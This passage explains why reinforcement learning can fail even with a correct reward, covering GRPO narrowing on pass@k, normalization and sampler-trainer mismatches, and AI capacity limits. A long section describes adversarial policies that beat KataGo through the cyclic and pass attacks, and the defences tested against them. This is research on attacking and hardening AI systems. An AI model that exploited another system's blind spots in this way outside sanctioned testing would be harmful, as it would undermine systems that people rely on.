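Lowering the learning rate alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points, so much of the benefit on these benchmarks may come from changing the policy less. The weighting helped more on tests outside mathematics, where pass@256 was 63.3% with F-GRPO, 57.9% with the lower learning rate and 55.9% with ordinary GRPO. The untrained model scored 70.7% on those tests, so F-GRPO only partly prevented the decline.

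### Can the base model solve more problems?

If training loses enough rare solutions, the base model should overtake its trained version when both get many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually solved more. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

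The gap grew as training continued. On competition problems held out of the training set, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@1 of 10.2% and a pass@256 of 69.1% before training. After 150 steps of GRPO these were 25.1% and 68.3%, and after 450 steps they were 28.3% and 63.9%. The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. Over the same steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, so most of that improvement did not carry over to new problems.

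A base model given hundreds of attempts could guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. They also found that on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do.

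Their own results are less uniform than that. On the held-out competition problems, a model trained with a different algorithm, Reinforce++, scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (69.7% against 69.1%). The trained programming model also solved a problem that its starting model had missed. These differences are small, but the higher pass@256 that Plyusov and colleagues measured with groups of two is stronger evidence that some ways of training narrow the policy much more than others.

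Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave the most direct reply. If a problem's success rate is $p$, raising it slightly increases the chance of solving the problem within $k$ attempts at a rate of

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k=256$ this is almost zero once $p$ reaches one in eight, because at least one of the 256 attempts is then practically certain to succeed. Further training on the problem can't improve its pass@256, but it can still hurt performance on other problems. In the paper's experiments, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

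Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. Chance accounts for some of this movement, but the result exposes a weakness in the original argument. Pass@256 is a net count, so it can fall even when the model gains the ability to solve some new problems.

Training only on groups in which every answer was wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's on hard benchmarks. Each wrong answer scored −1, without GRPO's comparison within the group, so the updates only made the sampled mistakes less likely. This probably helps by stopping the policy from settling on its usual mistakes. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems.

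Zhou's remedy treats the same groups in nearly the opposite way. If the base model fails a problem in all eight trial samples, Zhou replaces the GRPO update on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. In three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO. Since gains are reported for both remedies, it remains unclear which updates cause the most harm.

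Other replies question what pass@k shows about new abilities. Clay and colleagues argue that the limit holds only for sparse rewards, and Cai and colleagues did raise pass@256 with their curriculum. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that strengthening existing skills can bring new solutions within reach, because errors compound over a long solution. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, it succeeds about one time in three.

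Later evidence also supports the sceptics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. The paper also found that longer training produced a modest gain in reasoning on top of a much larger gain from better formatting. Yue and colleagues are therefore largely right about short training runs on easy problems, but their results do not establish a limit for longer training, denser rewards or a carefully ordered set of problems.

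### Entropy and the value of variety

Researchers often monitor narrowing through entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's outputs are:

$$H=-\sum_o \pi(o|q)\log_2\pi(o|q)$$

A policy that chooses evenly between two solutions has an entropy of one bit. If it chooses one of them 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Reinforcement learning usually lowers entropy because it moves probability towards the outputs that scored well.

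Lower entropy explains only part of the loss that Yue and colleagues found. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better over many attempts but still trailed the base model. A higher temperature spreads probability over all the alternatives, most of them wrong, so it is a poor way to recover a particular lost solution.

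Low entropy is not always a problem. If most of a policy's answers to an easy question are already right, making them more consistent is an improvement. If the base model never solves a question, there is no solution to lose. Zhou finds the damage on problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has a fair chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts.

Whether those problems matter depends on how people use the model. Someone who takes the first answer is much better off with the trained policy, whose accuracy on the held-out competition problems was more than double the base model's. The base model's advantage at 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can run that many attempts and recognize a correct one, for example with a proof checker or a good set of software tests.

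Variety matters more when further training follows. *Select and Improve* (2026) taught models to solve artificial multi-step problems by reasoning forwards from the start, backwards from the goal, or with a random mixture of the two, then trained them on harder problems with reinforcement learning. The forwards-only models levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backwards-only models at about 50%, because each method suited only one of the two types of problem. The models taught both methods learned which to use and did better. If an earlier round of training had removed one method, the models would have lost that choice, even if their accuracy had risen at the time.

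### Biases in GRPO's normalization

Even when the group contains the right samples, the update calculation can distort their scores. Liu and colleagues found two such problems in GRPO.

One distortion comes from the length of the replies. GRPO divides a reply's advantage by the number of tokens in the reply, so that each token receives an equal part. In the earlier example with two right answers out of eight, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. If one wrong answer is 100 tokens long and another is 1,000, each token of the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token of the shorter one. The update therefore discourages the longer answer less, even though the checker scored both 0. Among right answers, the division favours the shorter ones.

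The other comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. Without this division, a group with one success in eight has 44% as much influence as an evenly split group. With it, the figure is 66%, and a group with seven successes gets the same increase. Bay and Yearick showed that, for large groups, GRPO in effect gives a small improvement on a problem with success rate $p$ the weight

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

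Each problem's weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that problem. The weight is 2 when $p$ is one half and about 10 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. Average accuracy would give every problem the same weight.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with each algorithm. Under GRPO, replies kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on five benchmarks, with similar accuracy. Its replies still lengthened at first as the reward rose, so the bias explains only part of the growth that other researchers had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. All five divided by reply length, although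 PPO's formula does not.

The length bias is plainly a fault, but the difficulty weighting is more debatable. Bay and Yearick note that both versions have the same final goal, solving every problem, but weight problems differently along the way. Extra weight on hard problems may help rare successes, while extra weight on nearly solved ones encourages the overtraining that Chen, Zheng and colleagues describe. Removing the division helped in at least one other setting. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.06 in how faithfully an 8-billion-parameter model expressed its uncertainty, on a scale where earlier methods scored about 0.67.

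With or without the division, the update can also understate how unusual a rare solution is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that only groups with both right and wrong answers affect the policy, and on a hard problem those groups tend to overstate the policy's success rate. If the true success rate is 1%, a right answer should have a normalized advantage of 9.95. When it is the only success in a group of eight, GRPO gives it 2.65, because the group's success rate is one in eight.

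### When sampling and training software disagree

Developers usually generate replies with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both load the same parameters, but computers round numbers as they calculate, and the two programs may round at different points or add numbers in a different order. They can therefore assign different probabilities to the same token.

The policy gradient identity assumes that the samples come from the policy that the update is changing. If the sampling program has a slightly different policy $\mu$, the update instead estimates

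$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}\big[(R(o)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\big]$$

Even if every reward is correct, outputs that $\mu$ favours appear too often and bias the update towards themselves. According to *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the average difference in token probability is small, but for a few extreme tokens it can reach 1.0, meaning that one program gives the token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) warns that such mismatches can make training unstable or cause performance to collapse.

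A common correction multiplies each token's contribution by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the sampler's. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 2% and the trainer gives it 1%, the token appears twice as often as it should, so the correction halves its contribution. Developers cap the ratio so that a single odd token cannot dominate the update. This helps, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it corrects only the choice of each token given the text before it. The sampler may also have produced that earlier text too often.

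Even with the correction, parameters tuned under the trainer's arithmetic may not be the best ones for the sampling software, on which people will run the finished model. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls this the deployment gap and proposes using FP16, a number format with finer rounding than the usual BF16, in both programs.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) went further and made the two programs' probabilities identical to the last bit. Training on grade-school maths problems then reached a pass@1 of 73%, compared with 60% for the ordinary BF16 setup. The 13-point difference came from arithmetic, not the reward, though this is a single experiment.

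Some mismatches arise because samplers often exclude the least likely tokens, which raises the probabilities of those that remain. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the sampler report these adjusted probabilities, because otherwise the trainer corrects for a distribution that the tokens were not sampled from.

### Faults that look like a failure to learn

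Ordinary settings can have the same effect. Verma's practitioners' book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a run that used a widely recommended option to ignore replies cut off at the length limit. The option is sensible when few replies reach the limit, because an unfinished answer is weak evidence of the model's ability. In this run, many sound solutions were long enough to be cut off. The option discarded most of the batch, leaving too few replies in each group for their rewards to differ, and learning stalled. The usual training curves did not show the cause. Raising the length limit fixed the problem by letting the replies finish.

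Another of Verma's runs became unstable because of Liger, a package that speeds up training by combining several calculations. The run used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes its update from whole replies instead of separate tokens, but Liger's optimization assumed a different calculation. Turning it off fixed the problem. Verma recommends disabling such optimizations one at a time when a run goes wrong for no visible reason, and checking what fraction of the samples reaches the update.

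## Situations missing from training: the case of Go programs

A policy can also fail because training never put it in the situations that matter. The board game Go provides unusually clear evidence of this because its rules define the reward exactly. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

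KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in almost every game, even though it loses to human amateurs.

### How self-play determines the training positions

KataGo learned from games against itself, a method called self-play that DeepMind's program AlphaZero made famous. KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search then explores possible continuations, guided by both outputs, and selects a move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, each of which extends the exploration by about one position. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its estimates get closer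 to the results of the games. Leaving out some extra predictions that speed up learning, it tries to reduce

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\ell_{\text{move}}(\theta,s)+\ell_{\text{result}}(\theta,s)\big]$$

where $s$ is a position and the two $\ell$ terms measure the network's errors on it. The distribution $d_\pi$ describes how often each position comes up when the current program $\pi$ plays itself.

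In self-play, a Go program's own moves determine which positions it trains on, whereas developers choose the prompts that a language model trains on. If neither side plays the moves that lead to some kind of position, $d_\pi$ is close to zero there, and even huge errors there barely affect $L$. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so the network has to handle nearly all of them by generalizing from those it trained on.

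There were good reasons to expect self-play to expose a program's weaknesses anyway. Each side gains from the other's mistakes, so training should remove any habit that is easy to exploit. Idealized versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Practical versions may not, for example because they cycle through strategies that each lose to another, as in rock-paper-scissors. But some researchers had argued that such cycles become less common among strong players of games like Go.

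The result of a game can also be misleading about a position within it, even though it is correct for the game as played. Suppose White could capture a large black group, but the network overlooks this when playing either colour. Black wins, and training then treats the position as good for Black. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) checked self-play games against an oracle that gives the result under perfect play. It found positions in which the player to move should have lost but won.

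### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary much as KataGo was trained, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but the adversary had no access to the network's parameters. The adversary started with random parameters and would have lost nearly every game against the full program, so it first played an early version of KataGo without search, then later versions, and finally KataGo with increasing amounts of search. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

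The result was the cyclic attack, described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary forms a group of stones that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which the adversary encircles from outside and eventually captures. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

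With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary, using only 600, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72% of 50 when it used ten million. The last figure is imprecise, since 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence.

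More search helps, because a search that reaches the capture reveals the danger. Until it reaches the capture, the search relies on the network's estimates of the positions along the way, which are wrong.

Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally have no chance against either program.

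Humans transferred the attack more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

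### The earlier attack through passing

Before the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues had found a simpler one that depends on how computers score Go. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Their first adversary secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, passed while it was behind under the computer rules. The adversary then passed and won, because its scattered stones kept the area around them from counting for KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

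Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them and declare KataGo the winner, so it is debatable whether KataGo failed. Wang and colleagues argue that it did, because they had turned off its options for human-style play, its training had included variants of these scoring rules, and the network receives the current rules as an input. If the aim was to win under those rules, passing was a blunder and the evaluator was already correct.

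If the designers instead wanted KataGo to play Go as humans do, it had already won and passing was reasonable. The adversary would then be the one exploiting a flaw in the scoring. KataGo had not learned to game a faulty reward under either interpretation, but the dispute makes this attack weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can fail when the reward is correct. The attack also worked only when KataGo used little or no search.

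The researchers then changed KataGo's code to forbid passing while it still had useful moves outside its secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a new adversary against it, which learned the cyclic attack. This attack does not depend on a disputed scoring convention, because the captured stones leave the board and KataGo is behind under any normal rules. It also works against KataGo without the change.

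### Why ratings did not reveal the flaw

A program's rating depends on its average results, whereas an adversary looks for its worst result. If $W(\rho,\pi)$ is the probability that opponent $\rho$ beats program $\pi$, and $P$ is the usual mix of opponents, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim P}\big[W(\rho,\pi)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\rho}\,W(\rho,\pi)$$

The first can be close to zero while the second is close to one. The opponent that achieves the maximum need not be a good player in general. For example, the adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals.

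KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Even if KataGo lost all of those games, its win rate would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The people who train KataGo rate its networks only against one another. By mid-2026 they had played about two million rating games among 944 networks, or roughly 4,300 per network, since each game involves two. At Wu's estimated frequency, at most about four of each network's games would contain such a ring. The opposing network would probably misjudge the ring too, so it might not affect the result.

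Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo to practise and to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before.

### Three defences

The natural remedy is adversarial training, which trains the program on the situations that an attacker exploits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two forms of it and a different network architecture. The table shows how often adversaries won after they were trained further against the defended programs. The May 2023 result is from Wang and colleagues, the 27% figure is from *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

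| Defence | Attack | KataGo's or other program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
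| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other versions of the attack. After this training, a May 2023 network using only 32 visits won all 50 games against the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

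By December 2023 KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training, but another adversary still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found another weakness, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but a rule called superko forbids the move because it would repeat an earlier board position. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. A further adversary beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring. The adversaries received different amounts of training, so their win rates don't show whether KataGo became more or less robust.

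Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of adversarial training, alternating between KataGo and its adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games. The last adversary used about a quarter as much computation as the defended program, but it still won 42% of games against KataGo at 65,536 visits.

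A separately trained adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds won 81% of games against the defended program at 512 visits, using less than 5% of that program's computation. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4%. The original adversary had won almost every game against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the defence made attacks harder. The defence's main practical problem was that finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

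KataGo used a convolutional network, whose layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points on the board. Tseng and colleagues replaced this network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimated that the new program played as well as top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. An adversary trained further against the new program won 78% of games even at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

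### Missing positions or a network that misreads rings?

Wu suggested that the convolutional network contributes to the problem. To judge whether a group is in danger, the network has to count its liberties, which it can do by passing partial counts between neighbouring stones. This method can count each liberty once on a chain that branches but never closes, but on a ring the partial counts can travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same liberties again and judges the ring safer than it is.

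Two findings provide good evidence that the closed ring matters. Wu found that editing a position to break the ring usually corrected the network's estimate, even when the rest of the fight stayed much the same. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activity differed strongly in a few channels of one layer, and adversarial training changed those channels in a similar way.

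But Wu's explanation also depends on the training data. A method of counting that fails only on large rings would be right in more than 99.9% of ordinary games, so training is unlikely to replace it with a more complicated one. KataGo's improvement against the original adversary supports this, since it came from adding positions with rings to the training games while the scoring rules stayed the same.

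The gift attack, which involves no ring, is further evidence that missing situations matter. Wu found that the network's outputs in gift-attack positions did not change when the superko rule changed, even though the rule decided who would win. This is probably because the exact form of the rule almost never affects a normal game.

Missing positions don't fully explain the failure, however. After training on many rings, KataGo still misjudged rings of other shapes and sizes, though humans find these variations no harder. A better network might have learned a general rule from the same examples.

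Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested the effect of architecture more directly. They trained a convolutional network and a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers on the same million human games. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91% of the time. Because the training data were identical, the difference came from the architecture. But the researchers did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and retrained adversaries defeated the other defences.

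Both causes therefore seem to contribute. Few training positions required a correct method, and KataGo's architecture made the wrong method easy to learn. The vision transformer's defeats suggest that changing the architecture is not enough if self-play still omits most rings. A deeper transformer or another design might still generalize better, and a network like KataGo's might still be capable of judging rings.

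More accurate scoring could not have helped, because the rules would have scored any finished game with a ring correctly. The programs needed to train on games in which a ring formed and a player captured it. Starting games from ring positions may not be enough, because if both sides overlook the capture, the player who should have lost may win, which reinforces the original error. Repeated adversarial training provides an opponent that can already capture some rings, but it covers only the kinds of ring that the adversary has found.

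### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has continued to improve against ordinary opponents. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, with a two-stone head start, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. Pelrine had used the cyclic attack to beat an earlier version of KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

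KataGo's current robustness is much less clear. The newest published attack on KataGo itself appears to be against its May 2024 network. KataGo's training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026 but reported no tests against newly trained adversaries. In August, the Go analysis service AI Sensei adopted KataGo's new transformer-based network and reported fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Ju and colleagues' results give some reason to hope that such a network also handles rings of stones better, but the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was also a strong player and was still vulnerable.

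Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find attacks more efficiently. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might discover strategies like the cyclic attack without a separate search for them. To test either approach, or the 2026 networks, convincingly, researchers would need to train a new adversary against the finished program.

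## Behaviour beyond the model's ability

Even with a correct reward, plenty of samples and the right training situations, reinforcement learning can return only a policy that the model is able to express. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies that some setting of the model's parameters produces, the best possible result of training is

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi)$$

The model's observations, memory and compute limit $\Pi$. A policy outside this set may score much higher, but no update can reach it.

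### Two situations that look the same

Suppose a model faces two situations that it cannot tell apart. In the first, which makes up 70% of cases, action A pays 1. In the second, which makes up the other 30%, A pays −1. Action B always pays 0. The model has to choose A with the same probability $q$ in both situations, so its average reward is

$$0.7\times q\times 1+0.3\times q\times(-1)=0.4q$$

This is highest when $q=1$, so the best available policy always chooses A. It averages 0.4 and fails every time in the second situation. A model that could distinguish the two situations would choose A in the first and B in the second, and would average 0.7.

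Every reward here is already right, so there is nothing to correct. A heavier penalty for choosing A in the second situation would only shift the lost reward to the first situation. If the reward for A in the second situation were −3, always choosing A would average −0.2, so the best policy would always choose B and get no reward in the first situation.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a general bound on such losses. Suppose a model bets on whether an event will happen, and treats two equally common situations alike. In one the event has a probability of at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$, and in the other at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$. Compared with the best possible betting, the model must lose at least this fraction of its wins on average:

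$$\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, $\gamma$ is 0.4 and the loss is 44%. A model that could recognize the situations would win 90% of its bets, while one that could not would win 50% however it bet.

Lacking memory has the same effect as lacking information. In the T-Maze, a standard test, a signal at the start of a corridor indicates which way the agent should turn at the far end. An agent that cannot remember the signal has to guess. The best policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with it, according to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016).

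### Changing the observations or the size of the network

Experiments can isolate these limits by keeping the task and its reward fixed. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) varied what agents could observe. One task was a version of the survival game Crafter that hid the items the agent was carrying. Agents without memory did worst, agents with memory did better, and an agent that could see the items did best.

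More information does not guarantee a better result. In simulated walking tasks, a network with memory that received only positions sometimes beat a memoryless network that also received velocities. In those cases, something other than missing information limited the memoryless network.

For network size, the clearest experiment is by Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained AlphaZero on two board games, Connect Four and Pentago, where the rules determine the result exactly. The hidden layers of their networks had between 4 and 256 units, and every network received 10,000 training steps, by which point the results had nearly stopped improving. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, the expected score of a network with $N_i$ parameters against one with $N_j$ was about

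$$\frac{1}{1+(N_j/N_i)^{0.88}}$$

A network with twice as many parameters as its opponent would score about 65%, and one with ten times as many about 88%. The trend continued until the networks approached perfect play. Every program used the same amount of search, so the smaller ones were weaker because of their networks. The limits of what a small network can express may not be the only reason, since each program learned from its own games and the weaker ones had weaker opponents.

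Language models show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. Larger models generally learned more from the same problems, although the advantage grew more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. This result is harder to interpret because larger models also begin with more knowledge from pretraining and sample right answers more often. Neumann and Gros avoided this complication because all their networks began with random parameters.

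Changing the reward may make little difference when the model is too small. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching for information. With each of three differently shaped rewards, the model plateaued at 20% to 22% of answers exactly right during training. The paper attributes the plateau to the scale of the model and its data, but this is uncertain because the experiment included no larger model.

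### Absent, unused or not yet reached

A low score can mean that the model cannot learn an ability, that it has the ability but does not use it, or that it could learn the ability but has not yet done so. The first case may require a larger network or better observations. In the second, a better prompt may be enough. In the third, the same model may learn the ability with more training or a different method.

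*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) shows how a prompt or a different training method can reveal abilities that a model's score does not reflect. The researchers used a program that allows or blocks requests based on ten facts about each request, such as the tool and the destination. Given one decision, a model had to find a set of facts that guaranteed that decision, with none that were unnecessary. The model could not see the program's rules, but it had thirty turns to test altered requests and ask whether a set of facts was sufficient. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, the researchers could score every answer exactly.

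Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an exact answer in 58% of 120 cases. This rose to 75% when the prompt included one extra sentence telling it to remove any fact whose removal left the decision unchanged. The sentence revealed nothing about the program's rules, so Haiku already had an ability that it was not fully using.

The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0% before training. The researchers trained it on 2,000 worked examples of a simple procedure, which tries removing each fact in turn and checks whether the rest are still sufficient. Its accuracy rose to 92%, so a model of this size can carry out a good policy for the task.

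Reinforcement learning did not find such a policy. The researchers started from another version of Qwen3-4B, which had learned from 148 solutions by larger models and scored 53%. After 25 steps of training on the exact reward, its accuracy on new cases was only three points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model had stopped testing altered requests and spent all its turns asking whether sets of facts were sufficient. A longer run might have done better, but a more accurate evaluator could not have helped, because the reward had no errors to correct.

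Neumann and Gros found another case in Oware, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. Their largest networks played significantly worse than smaller ones, even though a larger network of the same design can represent every strategy that a smaller one can. Neumann and Gros suspected that the input format was the cause, because it used seed counts instead of only zeros and ones. They had seen large networks fail in a similar way on a simpler problem. There they kept the same reward and fixed the failure by accepting each new version of the network only if it beat the current one.

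Comparing models trained with the same amount of computation can also make a larger network look less able than it is, because it receives fewer training steps. Tan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed their 72-billion-parameter model at equal computation. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found that the best network size in two video games grew about 2.7 times for every tenfold increase in computation. In one of the games, Craftax, this trend reversed over a range of training budgets.

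### Testing for an ability

*Goal Misgeneralization* proposes a provisional test for whether a model is capable of a task in a given setting. The model is capable if people can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than it could learn the task from scratch. Tuning may mean rewriting the prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data.

The setting is an important part of the definition. When the DeepMind researchers turned the view upside down for the agent with the spheres, it got stuck near the top of the map. The flipped view contained the same information, so a network of the same design could presumably learn to navigate with it. Whether the trained agent still counted as capable would depend on how quickly it adapted. The Qwen3-4B model that reached 92% gave exact answers only 48% of the time on three authorization programs it had not trained on. Its answers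 there were usually sufficient but included unnecessary facts. Haiku, with the extra sentence, was right in all 47 of those cases.

Failing the test shows that the prompts, examples and amount of training tried were not enough, but some other setting of the parameters might still work. Anyone who had tried only reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B might have concluded that the model was incapable, but the worked examples showed otherwise. When a model never samples a success, training on demonstrations is a better test than reinforcement learning.

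Scoring can also make a model look less able than it is. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 appeared to be worse than Haiku at the authorization task, with exact answers in 50% of the 120 cases. In 55 cases it wrote prose instead of the required format, which ended the attempt with a score of zero. When it submitted an answer, it was right 92% of the time. The unfinished cases were mostly hard ones, so its accuracy on the full set would probably have been below 92%, but 50% is clearly too low an estimate.

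The evidence that a model lacks an ability is stronger when several kinds of tuning fail and a model with more parameters or better observations succeeds after the same training. The comparison of two network designs on the same Go games partly fits this description. In the example with actions A and B, the input lacks information the model needs, so no tuning could succeed without changing the input.

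### Uneven ability in current models

The strongest current models solve research problems in mathematics and still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures these mistakes with 544 questions in groups of four close variants, such as counting similar objects in different pictures. The benchmark tests finished models and does not show what rewards their developers used, so the models' errors are not in themselves examples of reinforcement learning failing with a correct reward.

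The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a group four times. The five models averaged 86% on this measure.

If every try had an independent 3% chance of failure, a model would get all 16 right about 61% of the time. The actual average is much higher, so the failures must be concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its recorded tries. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

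The leading models solved at least one question in every group, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely lack the underlying ability. That conclusion is reasonable for a broad skill such as counting objects. But a model that miscounts the same picture six times out of six may lack a narrower ability, such as separating overlapping objects.

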